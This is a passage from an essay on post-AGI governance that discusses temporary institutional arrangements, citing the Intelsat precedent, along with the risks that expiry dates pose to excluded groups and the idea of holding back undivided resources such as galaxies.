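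One remedy is to make the first arrangements temporary. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends this for new forms of global governance, along with delaying decisions about space. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests clauses that end an institution unless its members reauthorise it. Its precedent is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Starting under interim agreements helped persuade other countries to join Intelsat. Negotiations for a permanent version started after five years and took four more.

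An expiry date helps the parties to an agreement more than the people outside it. Moorhouse notes that if one side has become stronger by the time of renewal, the new terms will reflect that, and that both sides may race for advantage as the date approaches. A group that got nothing the first time would be in an even worse position, since it would have had no resources to grow with. Moorhouse also considers letting a later AI cancel deals that were plainly unwise when people made them. That could protect an excluded group if someone has the right to bring its case.

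The simplest safeguard may be to leave some resources undivided. If 1 per cent of a billion galaxies were held back from a settlement, ten million would be available for anyone wrongly left out, and nobody who already had a share would have to give any of it up.
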